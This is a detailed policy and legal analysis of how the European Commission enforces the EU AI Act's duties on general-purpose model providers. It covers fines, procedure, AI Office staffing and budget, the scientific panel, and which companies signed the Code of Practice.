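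### Grounds for a fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks "the relevant provisions" of the Act, ignores a request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access to its model for an evaluation.

Breaches of Article 55 fall under the "relevant provisions", so a provider that never tested its model risks a fine even if the Commission has no clear power to order the tests. The Future of Life Institute argues that the phrase also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model or appointing an EU representative. The Institute is probably right, because otherwise the Commission could never fine a company for hiding a systemic-risk model. A provider could still object that the article on fines lists some procedural failures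 separately, which would be unnecessary if "relevant provisions" covered them all.

The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Elsewhere in EU law, this is fairly easy to establish. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if its lawyers had advised that the conduct was legal. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, it held that authorities can fine a company even if its managers did not know about the breach.

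If the same standard applies here, a provider could not excuse itself by showing that an engineer left the model's weights exposed without telling anyone senior. It could argue that a duty to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity is too vague for a company to know when it is breaking the law. That argument is reasonable in a borderline case but weak for a provider that ran no adversarial tests. The Code of Practice weakens it further, because it publicly describes what the Commission accepts as good practice.

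### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a provider with a higher turnover.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
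| About €355 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | About €10.7 billion | About €10.7 billion | 3% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of a little over $400 billion for 2025. The table uses a rate of about $1.13 to the euro to convert this. Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's maximum fine is similar, at more than €9 billion.

The ceiling is harshest for small companies. Under Article 99, which covers most other fines in the Act, the cap for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. Few small companies can afford to train a systemic-risk model, but many could train a model large enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission would still have to keep the fine proportionate.

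A large company's potential fine depends heavily on whose turnover counts. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide to the Act's fines by the law firm Freshfields, assumes that the whole group's does. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a subsidiary that develops models could argue that its parent's revenue is irrelevant. The Court rejected a similar argument about data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen*, but the preamble to the GDPR expressly adopts competition law's broad concept of a company and Article 101 does not. The Commission would presumably reply that counting only the subsidiary's turnover would let a company reduce its potential fines by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue.

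The ceiling on fines depends on turnover in "the preceding financial year". In competition cases, this means the year before the Commission's decision, so the ceiling rises if a company's turnover grows during the investigation.

Under Article 101, the 3% ceiling applies to model providers on every ground, including withholding information or access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for withholding, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which does not appear in Article 101. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives the same figures for misleading public authorities under the Act's general penalty rules. The single ceiling removes an incentive to obstruct, because a company hiding a serious breach would not face a smaller maximum fine for withholding the evidence.

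### Periodic penalties

Article 101 sets out what the European Commission must consider when "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". However, the sentence that grants the power to impose penalties mentions only fines, and the article sets no daily rate or limit for periodic penalty payments. The Commission's implementing act also refers to these payments in its rules on time limits, but it does not state that the Commission can impose them.

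Christoph, the Future of Life Institute and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describe Article 101 as a power to impose fines and do not mention daily penalties. The article's reference to them is probably left over from an earlier draft or another law. The next sentence also has a drafting error, omitting "take" where it says the Commission "shall also into account" certain commitments. A court would be unlikely to read a power to impose daily penalties into a passing phrase, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires penalties to have a legal basis.

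If a provider keeps refusing to comply, the Commission can treat the length of the refusal as a reason for a higher fine.

### Setting the amount

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Neither the Act nor the implementing act gives a formula for applying these criteria. In competition cases, the Commission's guidelines start from a share of the company's sales of the product concerned, normally up to 30%, and multiply it by the number of years the breach lasted. Until the Commission has decided a few AI cases, providers can predict the maximum fine but will find it hard to predict the actual amount.

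Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a provider has made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice, but it does not specify whether they should lower the fine. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes Code commitments as a possible mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, if the provider has implemented them. A company that signed the Code but skipped the tests it promised should therefore expect no reduction. Its signature might even be used against it as evidence that it knew what was expected.

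A non-signatory has no equivalent promise of leniency, but could still argue that its own precautions made the breach less serious. The guidelines offer some help to both groups, because the Commission plans to consider that the market for outside model testing is still developing and that testers' methods may be inconsistent at first. A provider that looked for a qualified laboratory and could not find one would have a decent argument for a lower fine, or no fine at all.

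### From preliminary findings to a decision

Article 101(6) required the Commission to set out the procedure in an implementing act. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials were preparing a single act for investigations, evaluations and sanctions, drawing on precedents. The resulting act of July 2026 is binding throughout the EU. A committee of member-state representatives gave it a favourable opinion before the Commission adopted it.

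Once the Commission has opened proceedings for a fine and decided that it has a case, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14, according to PPC Land. The reply can be at most 50 pages long, with up to 4,700 characters a page, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

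Three weeks is a short time to respond to findings that may rest on months of testing. A provider that disputes the result may need to repeat thousands of test runs and find an outside expert to explain why the Office's method was wrong. It can ask for more time, but the Commission decides whether to grant it. The implementing act does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

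After it receives the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. As with documents from a complainant, the provider gets versions without business secrets, and the outside lawyers and experts who can see the full documents must not tell it what was removed. If a competitor's test results are removed as business secrets, the provider's own engineers cannot see them, even though they may be best able to explain why the comparison is misleading. The outside advisers have one week to request a version that they can share with the provider, which the Commission grants only if it is indispensable to the provider's defence.

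The provider has no right to see internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel, so it may never learn what the panel's members discussed before voting for a qualified alert. The Commission can disclose such documents if it needs them to prove a breach.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them if the provider supplied misleading information, if the model's systemic risks change significantly, or if the provider breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding. The last ground partly fills the gap in Article 93(3) on broken commitments, but only if the Commission had already opened proceedings over the original breach. The implementing act does not make breaking a commitment an offence in itself.

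The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the conduct took place or, for a continuing breach, when it ended. If a provider leaves its weights poorly protected until 1 March 2027, for example, the Commission can fine it until March 2032. If the Commission sends a request for information about the matter in June 2030, that restarts the five years, which then run until June 2035. Further steps can extend the period to at most ten years in total, or March 2037 in this example, plus any time the case spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and enforcement steps restart that period too.

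### Rights before other decisions

These rules on preliminary findings apply only to fines. For other decisions, Article 94 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Legislators wrote Article 18 for companies that make and sell goods. It requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least 10 working days to comment before acting.

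In an urgent case, the authority can act immediately, hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. This exception could be useful to the Commission, whose power to order interim measures has no clear basis in the Act. If a model were helping attackers shut down hospitals, the Commission could rely on Article 93 to restrict the model and on Article 18 to act before hearing the provider. It would still need to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, because the exception changes only when the provider is heard.

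### Review in court

A provider can challenge a fine in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts usually decide only whether a decision is lawful, and annul it if it is not. Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can also change the amount. They can raise it, so a provider takes a small risk by going to court.

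Unlimited jurisdiction does not cover decisions that require access to a model or restrict its sale. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticised the draft implementing act because it gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The association invoked Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy. The final act still gives providers no way to contest the terms before complying.

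A provider can ask the General Court to annul a decision requesting access and to suspend it in the meantime, but filing the case does not suspend the decision automatically. If the court refuses to suspend it, the provider has to give the evaluators access to its model or risk a fine, and winning the case two years later would not undo the disclosure.

### Conduct between August 2025 and August 2026

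Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 101 only since 2 August 2026. That leaves open whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach between those dates, such as failing to test a model released in October 2025.

The first argument for allowing such fines is that the duties were already binding. According to the Commission's guidelines, they applied even though they were not enforced in the first year. Article 101 makes no exception for breaches before August 2026, and the five-year limitation period has no cut-off at that date. Providers had also known since 2024 that fines were coming. If the Commission could never punish breaches from the first year, companies that ignored the law would have gained an advantage over those that paid to comply.

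However, Article 49 of the Charter prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The Court of Justice has applied this ban on retroactive penalties to competition fines, for instance in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005). Technology's Legal Edge explains that the Act's penalty rules took effect in August 2025, except for fines on model providers, which the Act specifically postponed by a year. During that year, the applicable fine was zero. A company could foresee that the Commission would later be able to fine it, but that did not make it liable to a fine at the time.

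The second argument is stronger for breaches that ended before August 2026 than for those that continued, because the guidelines announce fines for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date" (2 August 2026). A provider that still had not tested its October model by then could be fined, although the Commission should probably count the duration of the breach only from August. A provider that did the missing tests in June 2026 should be safe from a fine, and could cite the guidelines if the Commission departed from them.

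A missed incident report is harder to classify. If a provider should have reported an incident in March 2026 and still had not done so in August, the Commission could treat each further day as part of the same breach. The provider could reply that its duty was to report "without undue delay" and that the breach was complete once the delay became undue. Either way, the Commission could use documents from the first year to show what the provider knew by August 2026, which would help prove intent or negligence.

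The problem is different for models placed on the market before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Whether the ceiling deters large providers

Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. On a purely financial view, a fine deters a company if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €200 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing its model before a rival's. The maximum fine would be €600 million. If the provider sees a one-in-four chance of that fine, the expected cost is €150 million, which is less than the gain, but at one in two it rises to €300 million and skipping the tests is no longer profitable. A likely fine can therefore deter more than a higher maximum that the Commission seldom imposes.

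The probability of a fine may be low at first. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. A company may reasonably expect a warning and a chance to correct a breach before a fine. The Digital Services Act's ceiling on fines is twice as high, but the Commission's first fine under it, imposed on X in December 2025, was €120 million and came about two years after proceedings opened.

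The fine can still be a serious threat, because the percentage applies to turnover rather than profit. A provider that spends more on computing power than it earns would need its investors to fund the fine. If group turnover counts, Alphabet's maximum fine could exceed everything it earns from AI models in the EU, which would give its directors a reason to follow a fairly small part of the business.

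A fined company may also lose customers, particularly hospitals and banks that have to justify their choice of supplier. But neither Article 101 nor the implementing act requires the Commission to publish its decision. The Commission probably intends to publish it, since the implementing act lets it ask companies which parts of a decision contain business secrets.

Litigation can delay the final outcome for years. Intel fought a €1.06 billion competition fine from 2009 until the General Court annulled it in 2022. An AI provider would probably replace the disputed model many times during a case that long.

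## Building the AI Office, 2024 to 2026: staff, money and technical expertise

Whether a provider expects to be caught breaking the rules depends partly on how many AI Office staff can read its safety reports and test its models. In mid-2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports these figures from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

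### Units and leadership

The European Commission presented the AI Office in May 2024 and says it has six units and two advisers. Some of the units have little to do with supervision, such as the one that promotes research and robotics and the one that works on innovation.

Two units handle most of the work on general-purpose models. According to EUbusiness's description at the launch, the Regulation and Compliance unit helps with investigations and sanctions, and the AI Safety unit identifies the systemic risks of very capable models. In a case about Article 55, the safety unit would presumably test the model, and the compliance unit would help turn the results into a decision that would hold up in court.

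The safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3, had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran the unit in the meantime. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Politico, says the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse as head in January 2026. He is a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

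The unit head's lack of a technical background may matter less than it seems, because he has to get decisions through the Commission and deal with 27 governments, which a career official knows how to do. But he depends on his staff to tell him whether a provider's technical explanation makes sense.

The Commission does not publish the names of most of these staff, as is usual for its junior officials. The known recruits have relevant experience. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the unit's first staff member, Jan Brauner, had worked at the University of Oxford and RAND, and that Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute.

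### How the staff grew

Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, argued early on that the Office was too small. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted about 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. In the European Business Review version of the article, he recalled that the Commission had promised 80 more staff when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. He wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

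According to Transformer, the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. When its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to the Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* in Dagens PS.

Counts of the safety unit's staff differ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in late July 2026, and tportal reported 37. Virkkunen had said "over 40" a few weeks or months earlier. Some people may have left in between, or her figure may include temporary staff and experts on loan from national governments, whom the journalists did not count. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times still reported about 40 in September.

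The compliance and safety units together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. So about half of the Office's staff worked in supervision of some kind, and about a quarter worked in the safety unit. The compliance unit's 35 or so people also help to apply the rest of the Act, so they cannot spend all their time on models.

The Associated Press reported that the EU was "now expanding" the AI Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies (Fortune, 2026). These appear to be the jobs that Politis describes as about 40 contract positions, which the Commission expects to become available across the two units during 2027. If they are the same jobs, the Commission had to begin enforcement with its existing staff, and the two units will reach about 110 people if it fills every post and nobody leaves.

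### Pay, nationality and contracts

The Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so managers can do little to improve an offer to the right engineer.

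The AI Office faces obstacles to hiring besides pay. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, says there is also an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that few of the relevant experts are European, and that European experts often prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

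These restrictions reinforce each other. Suppose the Office needs someone who can fine-tune a large model to bring out hidden abilities. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world do this well. Most of them are not EU citizens, most of the rest already have well-paid jobs, and the few who apply must wait half a year. A higher salary would help, but would not solve the problem if the other rules stayed the same.

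Keeping staff is difficult too. At least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025. tportal reports that Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. In a unit of 36, two or three departures can remove most of the knowledge about one type of risk.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, told Politico that the Commission needs to change how it employs people as well as spend more. He recommends competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. The new posts for 2027 do not clearly offer that security, because they are for contract staff, who can normally stay in the Commission's departments for no more than six years. That may suit a researcher who wants a few years in government, but an investigation with appeals can last longer.

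### The budget

The Office's funding is harder to establish than its staff numbers, because the Office is part of a Commission department and its officials' salaries come from the general administrative budget. Transformer cites an estimate of €46.5 million by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The estimate includes the Office's work promoting AI, so it does not show how much the Commission spends on supervising models.

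Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 came with plans for more than 50 additional staff and €12 million from the Digital Europe Programme. The extra money for supervision would therefore come from a budget that promotes digital technology and its adoption in Europe, including the technology the Office supervises.

The additional staff were also meant to take on additional work. The proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, centralised the supervision of "a large number of AI systems" in the Office and included plans for an EU-level sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Officials who check whether a chatbot labels its answers properly have less time to examine the model behind it, and Christoph points out that the new tasks make the staff shortage worse.

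The European Parliament wanted a new Article 64(2a) to require proper funding for the Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The adopted text contains such a duty. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission will give the Office adequate human, financial and technical resources to work effectively and within reasonable timeframes. The duty is useful in a budget debate, but it includes no figure, and a court would probably leave the Commission a lot of room to decide what is adequate.

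The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a more reliable source of money by letting it charge the largest platforms an annual fee for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A platform with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers. A fee based on income would raise little from companies that still lose money, so a fee for AI models would probably have to depend on turnover or on the computing power used in training.

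### The scientific panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser

The scientific panel gives the Office access to experts who would not take a job in Brussels. The Commission set it up through Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 of March 2025. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) says the panel formally started on 2 August 2025, when the duties of model providers began to apply, but that its work was delayed.

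The delay lasted about a year. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission announced on 31 July 2026 that the panel had held its first meeting. The Office therefore had no working panel during the first year that Article 55 applied, either to advise it on testing or to send it a qualified alert about a dangerous model.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the governance and extreme risks of AI, chairs the panel. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 both met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum (a body of companies and civil society groups) to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

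The panel's 60 experts outnumber the whole safety unit, but they have other jobs and advise part-time, so adding the two numbers together would be misleading. They can tell the Office that a provider's test for biological risks is too easy, or help it design a better one, but they can't read every safety report or answer a provider's lawyers. A professor who agrees to carry out an evaluation also has to set aside several weeks for it.

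The post of Lead Scientific Adviser took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024. In May 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still vacant despite dozens of applications. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, nineteen months after the deadline and two days before its enforcement powers took effect.

Abate works on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will behave as specified. No one can yet prove much about a large language model this way, but the habit of asking exactly what a test establishes should help a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says he will support the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation. His tasks also include innovation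 and adoption, so he shares the Office's double role of promoting and supervising AI.

### Contractors, the Joint Research Centre and computing power

In 2025, the Office also invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety, a tender that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* covered when the Office announced it. The contracts were worth about €9 million in total, in six lots. Five of the lots each deal with one type of risk:

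- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use a model as much as from the model itself.

For each of these, the contractor must work out how the harm could happen, build tests for it and keep the Office informed as the risk changes. The sixth lot is for software that lets the Office run many tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Without common software, staff would have to connect each new model to each test by hand.

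A tender avoids some of the Commission's recruitment problems, because a contractor can pay market salaries and is not bound by the Commission's staff rules on nationality. But the sums are modest. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth €1.5 million, enough to pay for five specialists for two years at €150,000 each per year.

The Office also needs staff who understand its contractors' tests well enough to defend them. If a provider claims that a cyberattack test measures memorised answers rather than skill, the Commission has to answer that objection in its decision, and perhaps again in court. Contractors can explain how they built the test, but the Commission remains responsible for its conclusions from the results.

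The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has supported enforcement of the Digital Services Act since 2023 through a unit in Seville that analyses platforms' algorithms. Its researchers have also studied the weaknesses of the benchmarks used to compare AI models. The Office therefore has colleagues who already know how to inspect a company's technology and write up the findings for a legal case. But the Centre recruits under much the same pay scales and rules as the Office, so it can't easily supply people who have worked on the most advanced models. Virkkunen also mentioned ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the cybersecurity unit in the Office's parent department.

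How much computing power the Office needs depends on the kind of access it gets. If it tests a model through an API, the provider's servers do most of the computing. If it downloads a model with published weights, such as one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it has to run the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory if each parameter is stored in one byte. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640 gigabytes, so running one copy requires more than one such server or newer chips with more memory. Fine-tuning takes considerably more memory.

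The Commission can afford to rent that much capacity for a few weeks, but it would have more trouble finding hardware secure enough for unpublished weights that a provider has been ordered to hand over. The EU co-owns several large supercomputers through the EuroHPC partnership, but many universities and companies share them, so they are not well suited to files that foreign intelligence services might try to steal. This is another practical reason for the Office to test such models on the provider's premises.

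### Compared with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious comparison because it is a European government body that tests models from the same companies. It began in 2023 and had grown to about 250 people by August 2025.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit, plus some elsewhere | About 90 |
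| Funding | €46.5 million, including the promotion of AI | £100 million at the start |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Power to require access to a model | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| Power to fine a provider or restrict a model | Yes, through the Commission | No |

The UK staff and funding figures come from Transformer, which also reports that the institute can pay more than normal civil service salaries. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. The two funding figures are only roughly comparable, because neither is clearly an annual budget for testing models.

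The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Office. AISI can concentrate on research and publish its findings, while the Office also has to write guidelines, consult member states and prepare decisions that a court may examine in detail. The Office therefore needs more people to do the same amount of testing. In December 2024, Voss complained in the European Business Review that a single country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, even though it had no law to implement.

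Despite its size, AISI has no authority over companies. If it finds that a model helps people build weapons, it can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but it cannot order the developer to do anything. A developer that dislikes its methods can also stop cooperating. Providers must give the Office access, but the Office may lack the staff to use it well.

British findings could save the Office weeks of work by showing it where to look, but the Office must still carry out its own evaluation before the Commission requests mitigation.

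### How many people would be enough

Pour Demain concluded that the Office's planned staff and budget appear inadequate. Christoph reports that it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, the Czech website AI Founders reported on 8 September 2026 in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*. Dagens PS gives a figure of more than 150 people for overseeing the most powerful models. According to the researcher Théophile Touzet, about 35 people were doing this work in August 2026.

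The number of staff the Office needs depends mostly on how much testing it is supposed to do itself. Suppose an evaluation of one type of risk in one model takes six people three months. If all 36 people in the safety unit did nothing else, they could finish 24 evaluations a year, or 12 if evaluations took up half their time. Five large providers that each released three systemic-risk models a year would produce 15 models, and each may need tests for four or five types of risk. The Office could therefore examine only a small part of what comes onto the market and would have to rely on providers' own reports for the rest.

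On these assumptions, 160 people could not test everything either. If they spent half their time on evaluations, they could do about 53 a year, but testing 15 models for four types of risk each would take 60. They could still examine the most worrying risks of every major model. The recommendation therefore looks reasonable if the supervisor routinely checks companies' claims, but too high if it tests a model only when something has gone wrong.

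The target also looks achievable in terms of headcount. The whole Office grew by about 60 people between December 2024 and August 2026. If the compliance and safety units reach 110 by the end of 2027, they would need another 50 over the following three years, or about 17 a year, to reach Pour Demain's 160. That figure may not correspond exactly to these two units, since the compliance unit also works on AI systems. Finding the right people is harder, because the Commission can hire lawyers and policy officers much faster than engineers who know how to break a model's safeguards.

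The Commission has not accepted a target of this size. When Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen pointed to the safety unit's technical staff and ENISA's support. She added that companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access once the Office had its full powers. That is true of what the Office can demand, but Müller was also asking whether it could use what it received. The recruitment planned for 2027, which Politis links to policymakers' and experts' concerns about the Office's size, is a more substantial response.

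Uuk reports that in autumn 2026 Voss called the Commission's working methods unsuited to such fast-changing technology. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA argued in an open letter that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, test results and the amount of computing power used. The threshold for a systemic-risk model depends on computing power, and without that capacity the Office has to take the provider's figure on trust.

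Until the new staff arrive, the Office has to choose which risks to examine. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints. Its article wrongly treats the 36 officials as the supervisors of all AI in the EU, when national authorities oversee most AI systems, but the prediction is plausible for models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. The staff's expertise may push the Office in the same direction, since a unit with many cybersecurity specialists will find it easier to test a model for hacking than for manipulation or threats to fundamental rights.

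## August 2025 to July 2026: duties without sanctions for signatories and non-signatories

From 2 August 2025, a company that released a new systemic-risk model in the EU had to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. But for the next twelve months, the Commission could not demand the company's documents, test the model or impose a fine. It could decide which models carried systemic risk, because that power, in Chapter V, took effect at the same time as the duties. For almost everything else, the AI Office relied on persuasion, mainly through the Code of Practice.

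The duties also did not yet apply to every model on the market, because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count whatever a provider later develops from the same large training run as the same model. A company that released an improved version of its 2024 model in early 2026 could therefore argue that it was the same model and that the later deadline applied.

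### Who signed and who refused

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha among them. Anthropic signed too.

The European Commission's web page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 on 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began. Eight companies had left the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Cyber Institute, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gave no reasons on the page. Signatories can withdraw at any time. None of the eight is known for developing large models, so some may have found that they were not providers.

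These departures matter little for Article 55. Only the Code's safety and security chapter covers that article, and the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. All the large developers on the April list were still listed in August.

Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported, and OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to offer Europeans capable and secure models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Some signatories had reservations. Google's Kent Walker announced that the company would sign but warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Only weeks before it signed, Mistral had joined other European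 companies in calling for a two-year pause in the Act's main rules.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It said it supported AI safety, but Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. For Article 55, xAI is therefore a signatory like the others. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright in Article 53.

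Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a French law firm's analysis, dates the refusal to 18 July 2025, the same date as the Commission's guidelines. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back both the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them.

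Refusing to sign carried little immediate risk for Meta. The company trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk, but has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model in July 2024. The duties would apply immediately to any new systemic-risk model that Meta placed on the EU market after August 2025.

### Chinese developers

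No large Chinese developer has signed the code. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed, and none of them appeared on the Commission's list of signatories in April or August 2026. They do not seem to have explained their decision publicly.

The Act still applies to them if they place a model on the EU market, which includes offering the weights for download there. Whether Article 55 also applies is less clear. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission would have to designate such a model as posing systemic risk before Article 55 applied to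 it.

That classification also affects the basic duties. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or appoint an EU representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. So a Chinese company could have offered a capable open model just below the threshold in Europe all year without having to send the AI Office anything about it. A model above the threshold would lose that exemption, but the Office would depend on the company to disclose how much computation it had used.

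### Two ways to show compliance

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission explained how it would supervise providers that adhered to the Code and those that did not. Both have the same duties under the Act, so the differences concern how they show that they comply.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Way of showing compliance | Follows the Code | Uses other adequate means and explains why they are adequate |
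| Main documents for the AI Office | A safety framework, plus a report on each systemic-risk model | A report on the measures it takes, for instance with a gap analysis |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own methods satisfy the Act |
| Further requests | No increase announced | Possibly more requests for information and access |
| Unfinished measures in the first year | The Office assumes good faith | No specific promise |

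A gap analysis compares a company's measures with those in the Code. For example, a company that has its own staff test its models where the Code calls for outside testers would list this as a gap and explain why its method works as well. It might say that its testers do not report to the people who built the model and have previously found the same flaws as outside testers. The European Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example of how to explain compliance, so a company can choose another format.

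The Commission also warned non-signatories that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It explained that the AI Office would understand less about how they comply and would typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after its release.

The Code was published on 10 July 2025, only three weeks before the duties began, so the Commission made allowances for signatories. It acknowledged that some measures, such as protecting a model's weights against theft, take time to implement. In its answers about signing the Code, it said that the Office would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment. In its answers about the guidelines, it gave a fairly clear assurance that the Office would not do so in the first year, but promised full enforcement from 2 August 2026.

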